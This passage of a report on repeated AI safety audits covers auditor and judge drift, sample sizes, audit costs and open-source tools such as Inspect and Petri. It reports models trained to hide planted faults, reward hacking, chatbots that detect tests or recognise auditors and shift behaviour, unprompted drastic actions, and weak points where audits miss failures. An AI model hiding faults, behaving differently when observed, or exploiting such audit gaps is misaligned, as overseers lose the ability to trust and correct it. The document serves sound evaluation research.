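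The materials given to the auditor had an even larger effect. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor, access to an outside codebase cut the reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the scores were already close to the minimum and barely changed. The codebase was meant to make the scenarios more realistic. It may have limited the auditor's creativity, or the models may have cheated less because the task looked real, in which case the lower scores might be more accurate.

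Transcripts of the model's past behaviour instead raised reward-hacking scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark that the transcripts came from produced most of the same increase, probably because the description suggested ways to provoke the behaviour. The transcripts did not raise scores when the researchers described reward hacking in different words. The researchers recommend trying several auditor models before settling on a design.

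A new judge can change the results just as much. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), language models reviewed the same set of scientific papers and accepted or rejected each one. Moving to a later version of Claude Opus cut the acceptance rate by 52 percentage points, and moving to a later Gemini cut it by 53. Repeating the review with the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

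Newer judges are not always stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three pairs of successive open-weight models score research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor, and the evidence on Gemma was unclear. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. In a safety audit, a judge with this fault could make every version of a chatbot look equally safe.

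Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change in a judge, each of which needs a different response.

| What the new judge does | What the auditors should do |
|---|---|
| Scores everything higher or lower but keeps the same order | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Ranks the cases in a different order | Have the new judge score the old cases again |
| Gives nearly everything the same score | Not use the new judge |

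They estimate that about 200 test scores are enough to tell which of these has happened. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the method gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

### Making two audits comparable

The simplest precaution is to keep the same auditor and judge models, prompts, rubric, settings and rules for ending a conversation. Anthropic hosts SIM-VAIL's auditor and judge models, so outsiders can keep using them only until Anthropic retires them. Audit teams could instead run open-weight models on their own computers, as Zhang and Yang did. Nobody else can change or withdraw those copies, though they may be worse at playing a user or spotting subtle harm.

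A frozen test can also miss new weaknesses, as Mitra's Gemma 2 attacks did on Gemma 3. In a re-audit, auditors can repeat the old test to compare results with the first audit and add a newer one to assess current risks.

The chatbot's settings need the same care. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. An auditor who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change. Kaplan studied two small, deliberately altered models, so large commercial chatbots may behave differently, but testing both settings is a sensible precaution.

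If the old version of the chatbot is still available, the audit can cover both versions on the same day, using the same auditor and judge. Many of the judge's faults then cancel out. If it scores every conversation half a point too low, both averages are half a point too low and the difference between them is correct. The faults don't cancel if the judge treats the two versions differently. In a separate SIM-VAIL check, models scored their own conversations 0.9 points lower, on average, than other judges did. If one version of the chatbot also served as the judge, this bias could look like a safety improvement.

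The best time to compare the old and new versions on the same day is when the new one comes out, because the old one may no longer be available by the next scheduled audit, as Facchini found.

Once the old version of the chatbot is gone, the audit team can still have the new judge score the stored transcripts. Suppose the old judge gave the old version an average of 3.0, and the new judge gives the new version 4.0. If the new judge gives the old transcripts 3.8, the change of judge accounts for 0.8 points of the rise, leaving 0.2 to explain. Rescoring can't correct for a change of auditor model, because a different auditor model would have had different conversations with the old version. If the team has to replace the auditor model, it should first run the old and new ones side by side on a chatbot that is still available.

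*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adapts this idea to continuous monitoring. Its monitor regularly has the judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Since the examples never change, a shift in their scores can come only from the judge. In one test, Li replaced one Gemini judge with another without flagging the change to the monitor, which correctly identified the judge as the source in all 60 runs. The 375 SIM-VAIL exchanges that doctors rated could serve as such a set. The doctors' disagreements would matter little for detecting a change in the judge, since their ratings would stay the same.

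Li also found that an ordinary statistical test, repeated every time a new result arrived, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's monitor avoids this by using statistical methods designed for continuous monitoring, like those mentioned earlier.

Auditors can estimate the remaining noise by auditing the same version twice and comparing the results, which Kaplan calls a null test. SIM-VAIL's three repetitions make this easy, because the first run of all 30 profiles can serve as one audit and the second as another. Kaplan points out that studies of behavioural drift in deployed chatbots have generally not stated how small a change they could detect.

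### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations and an update raises that to 8%. To find out how many conversations it would take to detect the rise, auditors can use a standard formula for comparing two proportions, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can apply for them:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of conversations per version, p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a test that looks for changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 5% to 8%:

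n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

SIM-VAIL has 90 conversations per model. With so few, auditors would have only about a 13% chance of finding this rise statistically significant, even though failures had increased by more than half. The number of conversations needed to detect a change depends mainly on its size.

| Change in the failure rate | Conversations needed per version, roughly |
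|---|---|
| 5% to 18% | 90 |
| 5% to 15% | 140 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 5% to 8% | 1,055 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

SIM-VAIL reports average scores instead of failure rates. To use this formula, its auditors would have to define a failure, such as a score of 7 or higher. Averages use more of the information in each conversation and can often reveal a change with fewer conversations. But if most conversations improve slightly, the average can fall while the number of very harmful conversations rises, so an audit should report both the average and the failure rate.

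Even if auditors see no failures in 90 independent conversations, they can rule out only failure rates above about 3.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If a chatbot's true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3.3%. At that rate, a million similar conversations would include about 33,000 failures.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 independent prompts without a failure, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes nearly 3,000. Kaur argues that no test of a realistic size can provide much reassurance this way about very rare harms, and that people should look for other kinds of evidence.

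A more skilful test can provide the same evidence in fewer runs. Kaur describes a hypothetical procedure that makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one only 10% of the time. A single clean run would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a rare harm. A procedure that makes safe and unsafe models fail equally often provides no evidence of safety, so an auditor model that causes more failures is not necessarily a better auditor.

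Auditors also need to limit how many comparisons they make. If they tested all 13 of SIM-VAIL's mental-health dimensions separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 49% if the dimensions were independent. They overlap, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%. Using one overall score avoids this problem but can miss a change. In Kaplan's experiments, an overall score would have missed the effects of the harmful training, which appeared only in certain kinds of behaviour. Auditors can choose a few important dimensions before the re-audit and apply a statistical correction for testing more than one.

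### Why repeated conversations are not independent

The calculations above treat every conversation as independent, but SIM-VAIL's 90 conversations per model come from only 30 user profiles, with three conversations each. If a chatbot tends to agree with the user who has paranoid delusions, it will probably do so in all three conversations. The second and third show how consistently it responds to that user but add little information about other kinds of users.

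*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives a formula for how much repeated results are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of repetitions and ρ is the correlation between them. In SIM-VAIL, the correlation between repeated conversations was 0.75, so three conversations with one profile provide as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.75), or 1.2, independent ones. The 90 conversations are therefore equivalent to about 36 independent ones. If none of them failed, the auditors could rule out only failure rates above 8%, whereas 90 independent conversations would let them rule out rates above 3.3%.

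The figure of 36 is a rough estimate. The correlation describes scores rather than failures, and it includes differences between the nine models, so it is probably lower for a single chatbot. The true effective number should be between 30 and 90.

Repeating each profile more times would hardly help. If the auditors ran each profile 35 times, they would have 1,050 conversations, but by the same formula these would be equivalent to only about 40 independent ones. They would learn much more from 350 profiles with three conversations each, which would be equivalent to 420. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning a study around the number of independent units, such as different prompts, for this reason. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST recommends statistical models that account for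 the grouping, and simulations to work out the necessary sample size.

Repeating each prompt a few times is still worthwhile, because a chatbot may answer differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small Llama model 20 times on each prompt. A single reply matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of the prompts, and the majority of three replies matched it for 95%. Having the judge score the same answer repeatedly is less useful. The measurement-error study found that ten ratings of one item gave as much information as one to two independent ratings, since the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

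Auditors comparing two versions of a chatbot can detect smaller changes with the same number of conversations if they use the same 30 profiles in both audits. Suppose the average score rises from 6 to 7 for a profile with psychosis and from 2 to 3 for one with OCD. If the auditors compared the two audits as separate groups, the large gap between the profiles would make a one-point rise hard to see. Subtracting the old score from the new one for each profile gives a rise of exactly one point both times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out this method, called a paired comparison, for language models. The result still shows only how the update affected those 30 kinds of users.

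### Testing whether auditors find known faults

A re-audit may find fewer problems because the chatbot has improved or because the auditor missed some. Researchers can measure how often auditors find problems by planting faults in models and checking whether auditors identify them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked.

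An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%.

Giving the investigator transcripts from Petri lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%, but the effect depended on the fault. In 41 of 64 attempts, it identified the models that deferred to users, up from 17 without the transcripts. For models that withheld information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37. The investigator spent less time exploring on its own and often followed false leads from the transcripts. Two audits with different tools could therefore find different faults in the same chatbot, even if each found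 about the same number.

How the researchers had trained the models mattered even more. Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. If a company changed its training methods between two versions, a re-audit might find fewer problems only because they had become harder to detect. Anthropic also warns that differences between models in its own case studies may partly reflect scenarios that its researchers didn't find.

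These success rates don't apply directly to SIM-VAIL. Its judge checks for a list of known harms, which is easier than guessing an unknown fault. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise naturally, and the main results come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

But anyone repeating an audit can use the same method, because the AuditBench models are public and a few of them could be included in both the first audit and the re-audit. If the auditor model found the planted flattery the first time and missed it the second, the auditors would know that their test had become less sensitive. SIM-VAIL included a simpler check in which Grok 4 wrote deliberately good and bad replies, and the judge told them apart almost perfectly. This shows that the judge recognises obvious harm, but it doesn't test whether the auditor can provoke it.

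### Who the model thinks is asking

The comparison can also go wrong if the chatbot recognises the auditor. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied how models respond to different people in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the nonprofit lab Transluce in August 2026. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 identities: famous people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and members of the general public. Claude learned who the user was from details such as an email address, much as it would in Anthropic's programming tool.

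When the user appeared to be a famous person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. It refused borderline requests about as often as it did for the general public. Some individuals made a much larger difference. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. With the linguist Emily Bender, its suspicion rose by 14 points.

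The researchers then tested 24 models from six families with Askell's identity. Of these, 22 were less confident than they were with ordinary users, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The effect didn't steadily grow or shrink from one version to the next.

These shifts are mostly small, and none of the tasks measured serious harm. But an auditor may also be looking for a small shift, such as a rise in failures from 5% to 8%. If the first audit came from a well-known safety lab's account and the second from an anonymous one, part of the difference could come from the change of account. Using the same identity both times removes that problem, but the new version could still react to it more strongly than the old one did. To check for this, auditors can run part of the test on both versions under a second, ordinary identity.

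Reading the model's reasoning is no longer a dependable way to tell whether it has recognised someone. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. They still changed their behaviour. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

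The same uncertainty applies to whether a model detects that it is being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the SIM-VAIL audit, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best score in the audit, wrote "I think you're testing me" to evaluators in a different test (Fortune, 2025). If the new version of a chatbot is better at detecting tests than the old one, its score could improve without any change in how it treats real users.

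More realistic simulated users might make tests harder to recognise, but they are difficult to create. The UK AI Security Institute found that people trying to work out whether they were talking to an AI asked far more varied questions than machines wrote. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations can't reveal new problems before they happen. Simulated users can test how a new version responds to a dangerous situation before any real person has been in it.

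## What repeated audits cost and how to make them cheaper

Repeating an audit costs much less than creating one, because the auditors can reuse the prompts, rubric and software. But every run requires computing power and, usually, people to check the results. These running costs affect whether a single audit ever turns into monitoring.

### Four kinds of cost

Building a test includes writing user profiles and a rubric, then checking the automated scores against human judgment. For SIM-VAIL, the audit in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of single exchanges, and a psychiatrist scored 270 whole conversations. If rating an exchange takes five minutes and scoring a conversation takes 15, the checking alone took about 108 hours, or roughly $5,400 to $16,200 at $50 to $150 an hour.

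Refreshing a test means replacing attacks that no longer work, or replacing auditor and judge models that their providers have retired. Running it uses tokens, which providers charge for. Reviewing the results means paying people to read some of the transcripts, confirm the failures and look for any the judge model missed.

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, surveyed 119 papers on shortening tests of language models. They give this formula for the total cost of K runs:

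total cost = build + refresh + (run₁ + run₂ + … + run_K)

The cost of a run includes any human checks and any further testing needed because a shortened test gave an unreliable result. Ling and colleagues want researchers who combine human hours with monetary costs to state how they convert the hours into money.

Suppose a test costs $10,000 to build and $32 in tokens to run. Not counting the cost of refreshing the test or paying reviewers, one audit costs $10,032 and twelve cost $10,384, or about $865 each. Anyone who commissions one audit has already paid for most of what monitoring needs, apart from the reviewers.

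### A year of audits for one chatbot

The budget below is for an audit built like SIM-VAIL, with that study's median of eight exchanges per conversation. The token counts are assumptions: 200 for each message from the simulated user, 400 for each reply, 2,000 for the auditor's instructions and 4,000 for the judge's rubric.

| Model | Input tokens per conversation | Output tokens per conversation |
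|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 32,800 | 1,600 |
| Chatbot | 18,400 | 3,200 |
| Judge | 8,800 | 1,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | 6,000 |

The input is so much larger because the auditor and the chatbot each have to process the whole conversation again before every new message. According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in September 2026. If all three models cost that much, the price of a conversation would be:

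0.06 × $4 + 0.006 × $20 = $0.36

With GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50, it would be $0.90. With GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 and $1.20, it would be about $0.02.

A run can have 90 conversations, like SIM-VAIL, or 1,055, enough to detect a rise in failures from 5% to 8%. The larger run would need many more user profiles and so would also cost more to build. Reruns after detected changes are budgeted at 0.86 a year, the average number of changes per endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues found in their hourly monitoring. That makes 1.86 runs a year in total, plus 14 cents for the monitoring.

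The low estimate for human review assumes that one person earning $50 an hour reviews a tenth of the conversations, spending ten minutes on each. The high estimate assumes that two specialists, each earning $150 an hour, both review the same third of the conversations and spend 20 minutes on each. The psychiatrist scored a third of the conversations for SIM-VAIL.

| Policy | Tokens, 90 conversations | Review, 90 conversations | Tokens, 1,055 conversations | Review, 1,055 conversations |
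|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | $32 | $75–$3,000 | $380 | $880–$35,200 |
| Monthly audits | $389 | $900–$36,000 | $4,558 | $10,600–$422,400 |
| Annual audit plus reruns after detected changes | $60 | $140–$5,600 | $707 | $1,640–$65,500 |

The cost depends most on the assumptions about human review. Even the low estimate for review is more than twice the cost of the tokens, and the high estimate is over 90 times that cost. A team that skipped review could run the larger audit every month for less than $5,000 a year, but it would rely entirely on the judge model.

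Among the computing assumptions, the choice of model affects the cost most, since a conversation costs 47 times as much with Astra as with Luna. Auditors can't choose the price of the chatbot they are testing, but they can choose the auditor and judge models, which account for about 60% of the token bill in this example.

The token counts could also be too low. If each model generated 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before every message or set of scores, a conversation would cost $0.70 instead of $0.36, because OpenAI bills hidden reasoning as output. SIM-VAIL also scores every exchange separately, which would add about $0.41 if the judge had to process the conversation so far each time. But OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for input it has recently processed and stored, which could reduce the original $0.36 by up to 40%.

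Prices can change within the year. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists cuts from July and August 2026. Before those cuts, the same conversation would have cost $0.48 with Sol and almost $0.10 with Luna. But cheaper tokens don't necessarily make the newest models cheaper to test. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking them is growing 3 to 18 times a year, as models get larger and do more reasoning.

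Agents are more expensive to test than chatbots because one task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists costs of $64 to $2,270 for one run of one agent on one benchmark.

Rerunning the audit after detected changes is cheap only if changes are rare and the alarms are reliable. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on OpenAI's endpoints but 2.2 per year on those hosted by Fireworks. Aliases can change more often. DeepSeek made ten releases under one name in 19 months, which would have meant about six reruns a year. False alarms could cost even more. Hourly checks at the ordinary 5% threshold would produce about 438 false alarms a year, and rerunning even the smaller audit after every one would cost about $14,000 a year in tokens.

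### Shortening a test at Meta

Auditors can also save money by running only part of the test. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied how well this works for an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. An automated grader marks each answer pass or fail.

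She and Lin collected 574 runs of this test over 52 days while Meta kept developing the agent. They used the first 287 runs to learn how difficult each question was. They then checked how closely different methods could estimate each later run's full score from only some of the questions.

The simplest method is to choose a random subset and report its pass rate. To build a difficulty-stratified subset, She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into groups of about equal size and took one from the middle of each. The subset therefore has roughly the same mix of easy and hard questions as the full test, and every run uses the same questions.

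Adaptive testing, which some computerised exams for people also use, chooses each question based on the answers so far. The basic version estimates the agent's ability, θ, and uses it with the question's difficulty, β, to predict the chance of a pass:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

P is 50% when θ equals β and 88% when θ is 2 points higher. The software chooses the question with the highest P × (1 − P), because its result is the hardest to predict and the most informative about the agent's ability. That value is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.10 when P is 88%. After each answer, the software updates θ and chooses again. At the end, it predicts the results of the questions it skipped. A more elaborate version estimates several abilities instead of one.

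She and Lin also tried reusing old verdicts. If the agent had nearly always passed or consistently failed a question over the previous week, they recorded the same result without running the question again.

| Method | Average error with about 100 questions | Average error with about 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 2.94 points | 1.79 points |
| Difficulty-stratified subset | 2.65 points | 1.40 points |
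| Adaptive testing, one ability | 2.92 points | 1.37 points |
| Adaptive testing, several abilities | 1.97 points | 1.03 points |
| Old verdicts for the remaining questions | 7.36 points | 4.62 points |

The best method estimated the pass rate to within 1.03 percentage points on average, using 200 questions (38.5% of the full test). Meta nevertheless adopted the difficulty-stratified subsets because the software can send all the questions at once, which makes them easier to run, and developers can compare two versions of the agent question by question.

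The stratified subsets also worked on five other families of agents without adjustment. With 200 questions, their average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random subsets. Fourteen runs from a single day produced a subset about as accurate as one based on four weeks of runs. She and Lin suggest this may be because the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day.

Shi and colleagues shorten individual tasks instead. Their software uses the behavior of earlier agents to predict whether an agent will succeed or fail, and stops it once either outcome looks nearly certain. This removed 13% to 26% of the steps on three benchmarks, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time.

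### Why safety tests are harder to shorten

She and Lin measured how well a short test estimates the overall score and ranks different runs. They didn't measure how often the test misses a regression, which they list as future work. An average error of one point may be acceptable for a data agent, but it is large for a safety audit meant to detect a rise in failures from 5% to 8%.

A small average error can also hide a rare but severe failure. Suppose a chatbot encourages suicide in one of 519 test conversations. A random subset of 200 would miss that conversation 61% of the time. The overall pass rate would hardly show the omission, because one conversation changes it by only 0.2 points.

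If the auditors used the same subset every month, they could miss this failure all year. If they drew a new random subset each month, the chance that all twelve runs would omit that conversation would be 0.3%. Auditors could therefore keep some questions fixed for comparison and rotate the others. They should always include the scenarios in which a bad answer could lead to someone's death, because omitting them would save little money.

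Adaptive testing can also miss new failures. If a chatbot has a 99% chance of passing a question, P × (1 − P) is only about 0.01, so the software will usually choose a different question. This makes sense for estimating an average, but a new version may have started to fail the questions the software skips.

Reusing old verdicts is the least suitable method for a re-audit, because it assumes that the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed, which is what the re-audit is meant to test. If a chatbot had refused to explain how to build a bomb all last week, the auditors would record another refusal today without asking. A reasonably safe chatbot passes most safety questions nearly every time, so the auditors would ask very few. At Meta, this method gave the least accurate scores even though the old verdicts were at most a week old.

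Stopping a conversation early is also risky, because in SIM-VAIL concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. An auditor who stopped after three harmless replies would save money but could miss a concerning eighth reply.

Past results are also less useful when a new model behaves very differently from earlier ones. Ling and colleagues note that random subsets may then do as well as more elaborate methods. She and Lin recommend recalibrating a shortened test after material changes to the model, prompts or tools, and running the full test from time to time. Those changes are also the usual reason for a re-audit, so auditors should budget for a full test with each new version and use shorter tests in between.

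### Reviewing fewer conversations

Because people cost more than tokens, auditors can save the most by using reviewers' time well. Ling and colleagues describe methods in which a cheap judge model scores every conversation and people check only a sample. If the sample is random, the auditors can use the disagreements to correct the judge's overall result:

corrected failure rate = judge's rate for all conversations + (reviewers' rate for the sample − judge's rate for the sample)

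Suppose the judge finds failures in 5% of 1,055 conversations. In a random sample of 100 of them, the judge finds five failures and the reviewers find seven. Adding the difference of two percentage points to the judge's overall rate gives a corrected rate of 7%. On the high estimate, reviewing 100 conversations costs $10,000, while reviewing a third of the run costs $35,200.

With so few reviews, the correction could easily be wrong by several percentage points. It can show that a judge misses a large share of failures, but it can't confirm that the failure rate rose from 5% to 8%. Reviewers also need to read some conversations the judge labeled safe. Reading only the flagged ones would let them remove false alarms but not find failures the judge missed.

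### DailyBench and other small budgets

Even a few dollars a day can be too much for a project without funding. Jacob Phillips's DailyBench ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, or 25 cents for each test of each model. It had used about $200 by then. A full year would have cost $1,825, less than half the token bill for the larger monthly audit of a single chatbot.

GardenBench has a larger budget, funded by two Canadian research councils. It tests models from seven companies on everyday tasks every day, for up to $50 per run, or about $18,000 a year. In a July 2026 trial, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model. GardenBench measures capabilities, not safety, and it is too new to show whether daily testing can continue after the grant funding ends.

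A University of Basel project has run for longer on much less money. RISE (2026) reports sending 60,896 requests to 65 models for a humanities benchmark between March 2025 and March 2026. The requests cost about $453 in total.

### Who could pay

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe the infrastructure for evaluating AI as a public good that everyone needs but no single organisation has enough incentive to build alone. They run a shared database of test results and estimate that reproducing those results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without human labelling or repeated runs.

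Businesses could spend far less on safety audits by sharing results. Suppose 1,000 businesses build chatbots on the same model, and each runs the larger audit of that model every month. Together they would spend about $4.6 million a year on tokens. A single shared monthly audit would cost $4,558 a year and could give them roughly the same information.

The model's provider can most easily afford that audit. It earns money from the model, knows when an update is coming and can test its own app directly. However, it has a reason to prefer a lenient test. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues point out that developers can publish results that flatter their models and leave out the failures. If the provider instead gave outside auditors free use of its API, it could withdraw that access after a critical report.

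A regulator could reduce this conflict by charging providers a fee and choosing the auditors itself. It could also have every major chatbot audited, including those that no researcher has chosen to study. But a regulator's funding can change with the government, and public bodies may struggle to hire enough specialists. The laws described earlier instead place the duty on companies, such as a chatbot's operator or an employer that uses a hiring tool.

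A business that deploys someone else's model has to do at least some of the testing itself. A bank, for example, may add its own instructions, documents and filters, which an audit of the underlying model won't cover. The bank also has a good reason to pay for testing, since its customers will blame it for bad advice. A small clinic has the same need but may not be able to afford specialist reviewers. Neither business has much reason to publish what it finds.

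Charities and research councils can pay for tests that no company wants to commission, and they don't depend on the result. A grant that lasts a few years is well suited to building a test, which is a single project with a clear end, but poorly suited to monitoring, which has no end date.

It would make sense for grants to pay for building tests, for providers to pay for repeated audits of their models through a fund they don't control, and for businesses to pay for testing whatever they add. Human review needs the most secure funding, because it is the largest expense and the easiest to cut without changing how often the audit runs.

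## Open-source audit tools as a means of governance

A grant to build a test achieves more if other auditors can use the test too. Several of the main audit tools are open source, so anyone can read, run and adapt the code. If researchers, companies and regulators share the same tools, people outside a company can check its safety claims without first inventing a test.

### What the main tools do

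The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect in May 2024 as general-purpose software for testing language models. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, every test has three parts. A dataset holds the prompts, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. A solver gets a response from the model, through a single request or a longer exchange. A scorer grades the response by comparing text or using a judge model. For a chatbot audit, the dataset might hold 100 messages from people in distress and a description of a safe reply to each. Inspect saves a log of every run, and an auditor can repeat the test on a new version by changing the model's name in the command.

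Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates whole conversations. It starts from a scenario, usually a short set of instructions. As Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains, the auditor model invents a user, writes a system prompt and talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns. If the model resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions and cites the messages behind each score. Petri comes with more than 170 scenarios, including one about flattering a user during a manic episode, and users can write their own.

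Petri tests for many kinds of bad behaviour, while Bloom measures one kind in depth. Bloom's user describes the behaviour, such as going along with delusions, and a model writes varied scenarios that might provoke it. An auditor model acts these out and a judge model scores the conversations. Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025 with results for four behaviours on 16 models.

Singapore's Project Moonshot combines standard benchmarks with red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The OECD's *Project Moonshot* lists developers, compliance teams and owners of AI systems as the tool's intended users, and says they can test an application before and after deployment.

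| Tool | Released by | Current maintainer | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AISI | UK AISI | Tests by UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, and the nonprofit evaluators METR and Apollo Research |
| Petri | Anthropic | Meridian Labs, working with UK AISI's Red Team | Anthropic's assessments of new Claude models; UK AISI's tests for sabotage of AI research; outside studies |
| Bloom | Anthropic | Meridian Labs, for the version that runs on Petri | Anthropic's tests of 16 models |
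| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation | AI Verify Foundation | Singapore's voluntary testing guidelines |

Inspect has an MIT licence, according to UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), and AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023) has an Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let anyone use, change and sell the software, as long as they keep the licence notice. An auditor can therefore keep an old copy of either tool indefinitely, but not of a commercial model that the provider can retire.

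### The work of keeping the tools running

Open-source audit tools need people to maintain them. UK AISI published ten versions of Inspect in September 2026. Frequent releases keep a tool working as companies change their APIs, but an auditor who records only the name "Inspect" won't know which version the first audit used.

The tests need upkeep, as does the software that runs them. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests, most of which began as separate research projects. In a funding appeal, Arcadia Impact, which maintained the collection at the time, argued that without it, people would have to use code that researchers had stopped maintaining. Arcadia counted more than 90 tests as of September 2025. By June 2026 there were more than 200, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

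A London nonprofit now maintains the collection, and Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* says that only contributors approved in advance can add code. Others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them, or list their own tests in a separate register. Anyone can still read and copy the code, but a small group decides what goes into the version that most people will use.

Petri also shows how updating an audit tool can affect comparisons between audits. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, and rewrote some old ones to make them more realistic. Several models then scored lower on "unprompted initiative", or taking drastic action that nobody asked for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, because the rewritten versions placed them later in the conversation,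 among mundane material. A re-audit with the updated scenarios could therefore have shown an improvement in a model that hadn't changed.

Petri 3.0 followed in May, with changes that can break programs written for the earlier version. Meridian Labs has kept Petri 2.0 available, so someone who wants to compare a new chatbot with one tested in February can still use it, provided the auditor and judge models used then are also available.

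Another problem is that auditors rely heavily on one tool, Inspect. UK AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research all use it, and Petri runs on it. If Inspect had a fault that hid certain failures, several apparently independent audits could all miss them. Open code makes such a fault easier to find, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. But agreement between two auditors is stronger evidence if they used different software.

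### Repeating a finding on a new version

The main argument for open tools is that anyone can repeat an audit when the model changes. The clearest documented example of repeated use comes from a developer, Anthropic, which has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri changed during that time, so scores from different assessments are comparable only if Anthropic used the same scenarios and judges or retested the older models.

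Outsiders have used Petri to audit models they didn't build. *Audit tools of the trade* lists several such studies, including an independent safety evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. SIM-VAIL, the mental-health audit described earlier, also runs on Petri. These studies show that outsiders can audit a model without the developer's help. To repeat an audit exactly on the model's next version, a new team needs the original scenarios and settings as well as access to Petri.

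Two teams can get different results from what seems to be the same test. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta. Its reported scores on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, included both 63.7 and 48.8 because the teams used different testing software. If one score had come from an audit and the other from a re-audit, the model would have seemed to gain or lose about 15 points even though its weights had not changed.

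### Saving small organisations the cost of building a test

Apollo Research's experience is good evidence that shared tools save work. Apollo tried Inspect for three months, then retired its own testing software and began building all its new tests on Inspect. It said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR built a cloud platform on top of Inspect.

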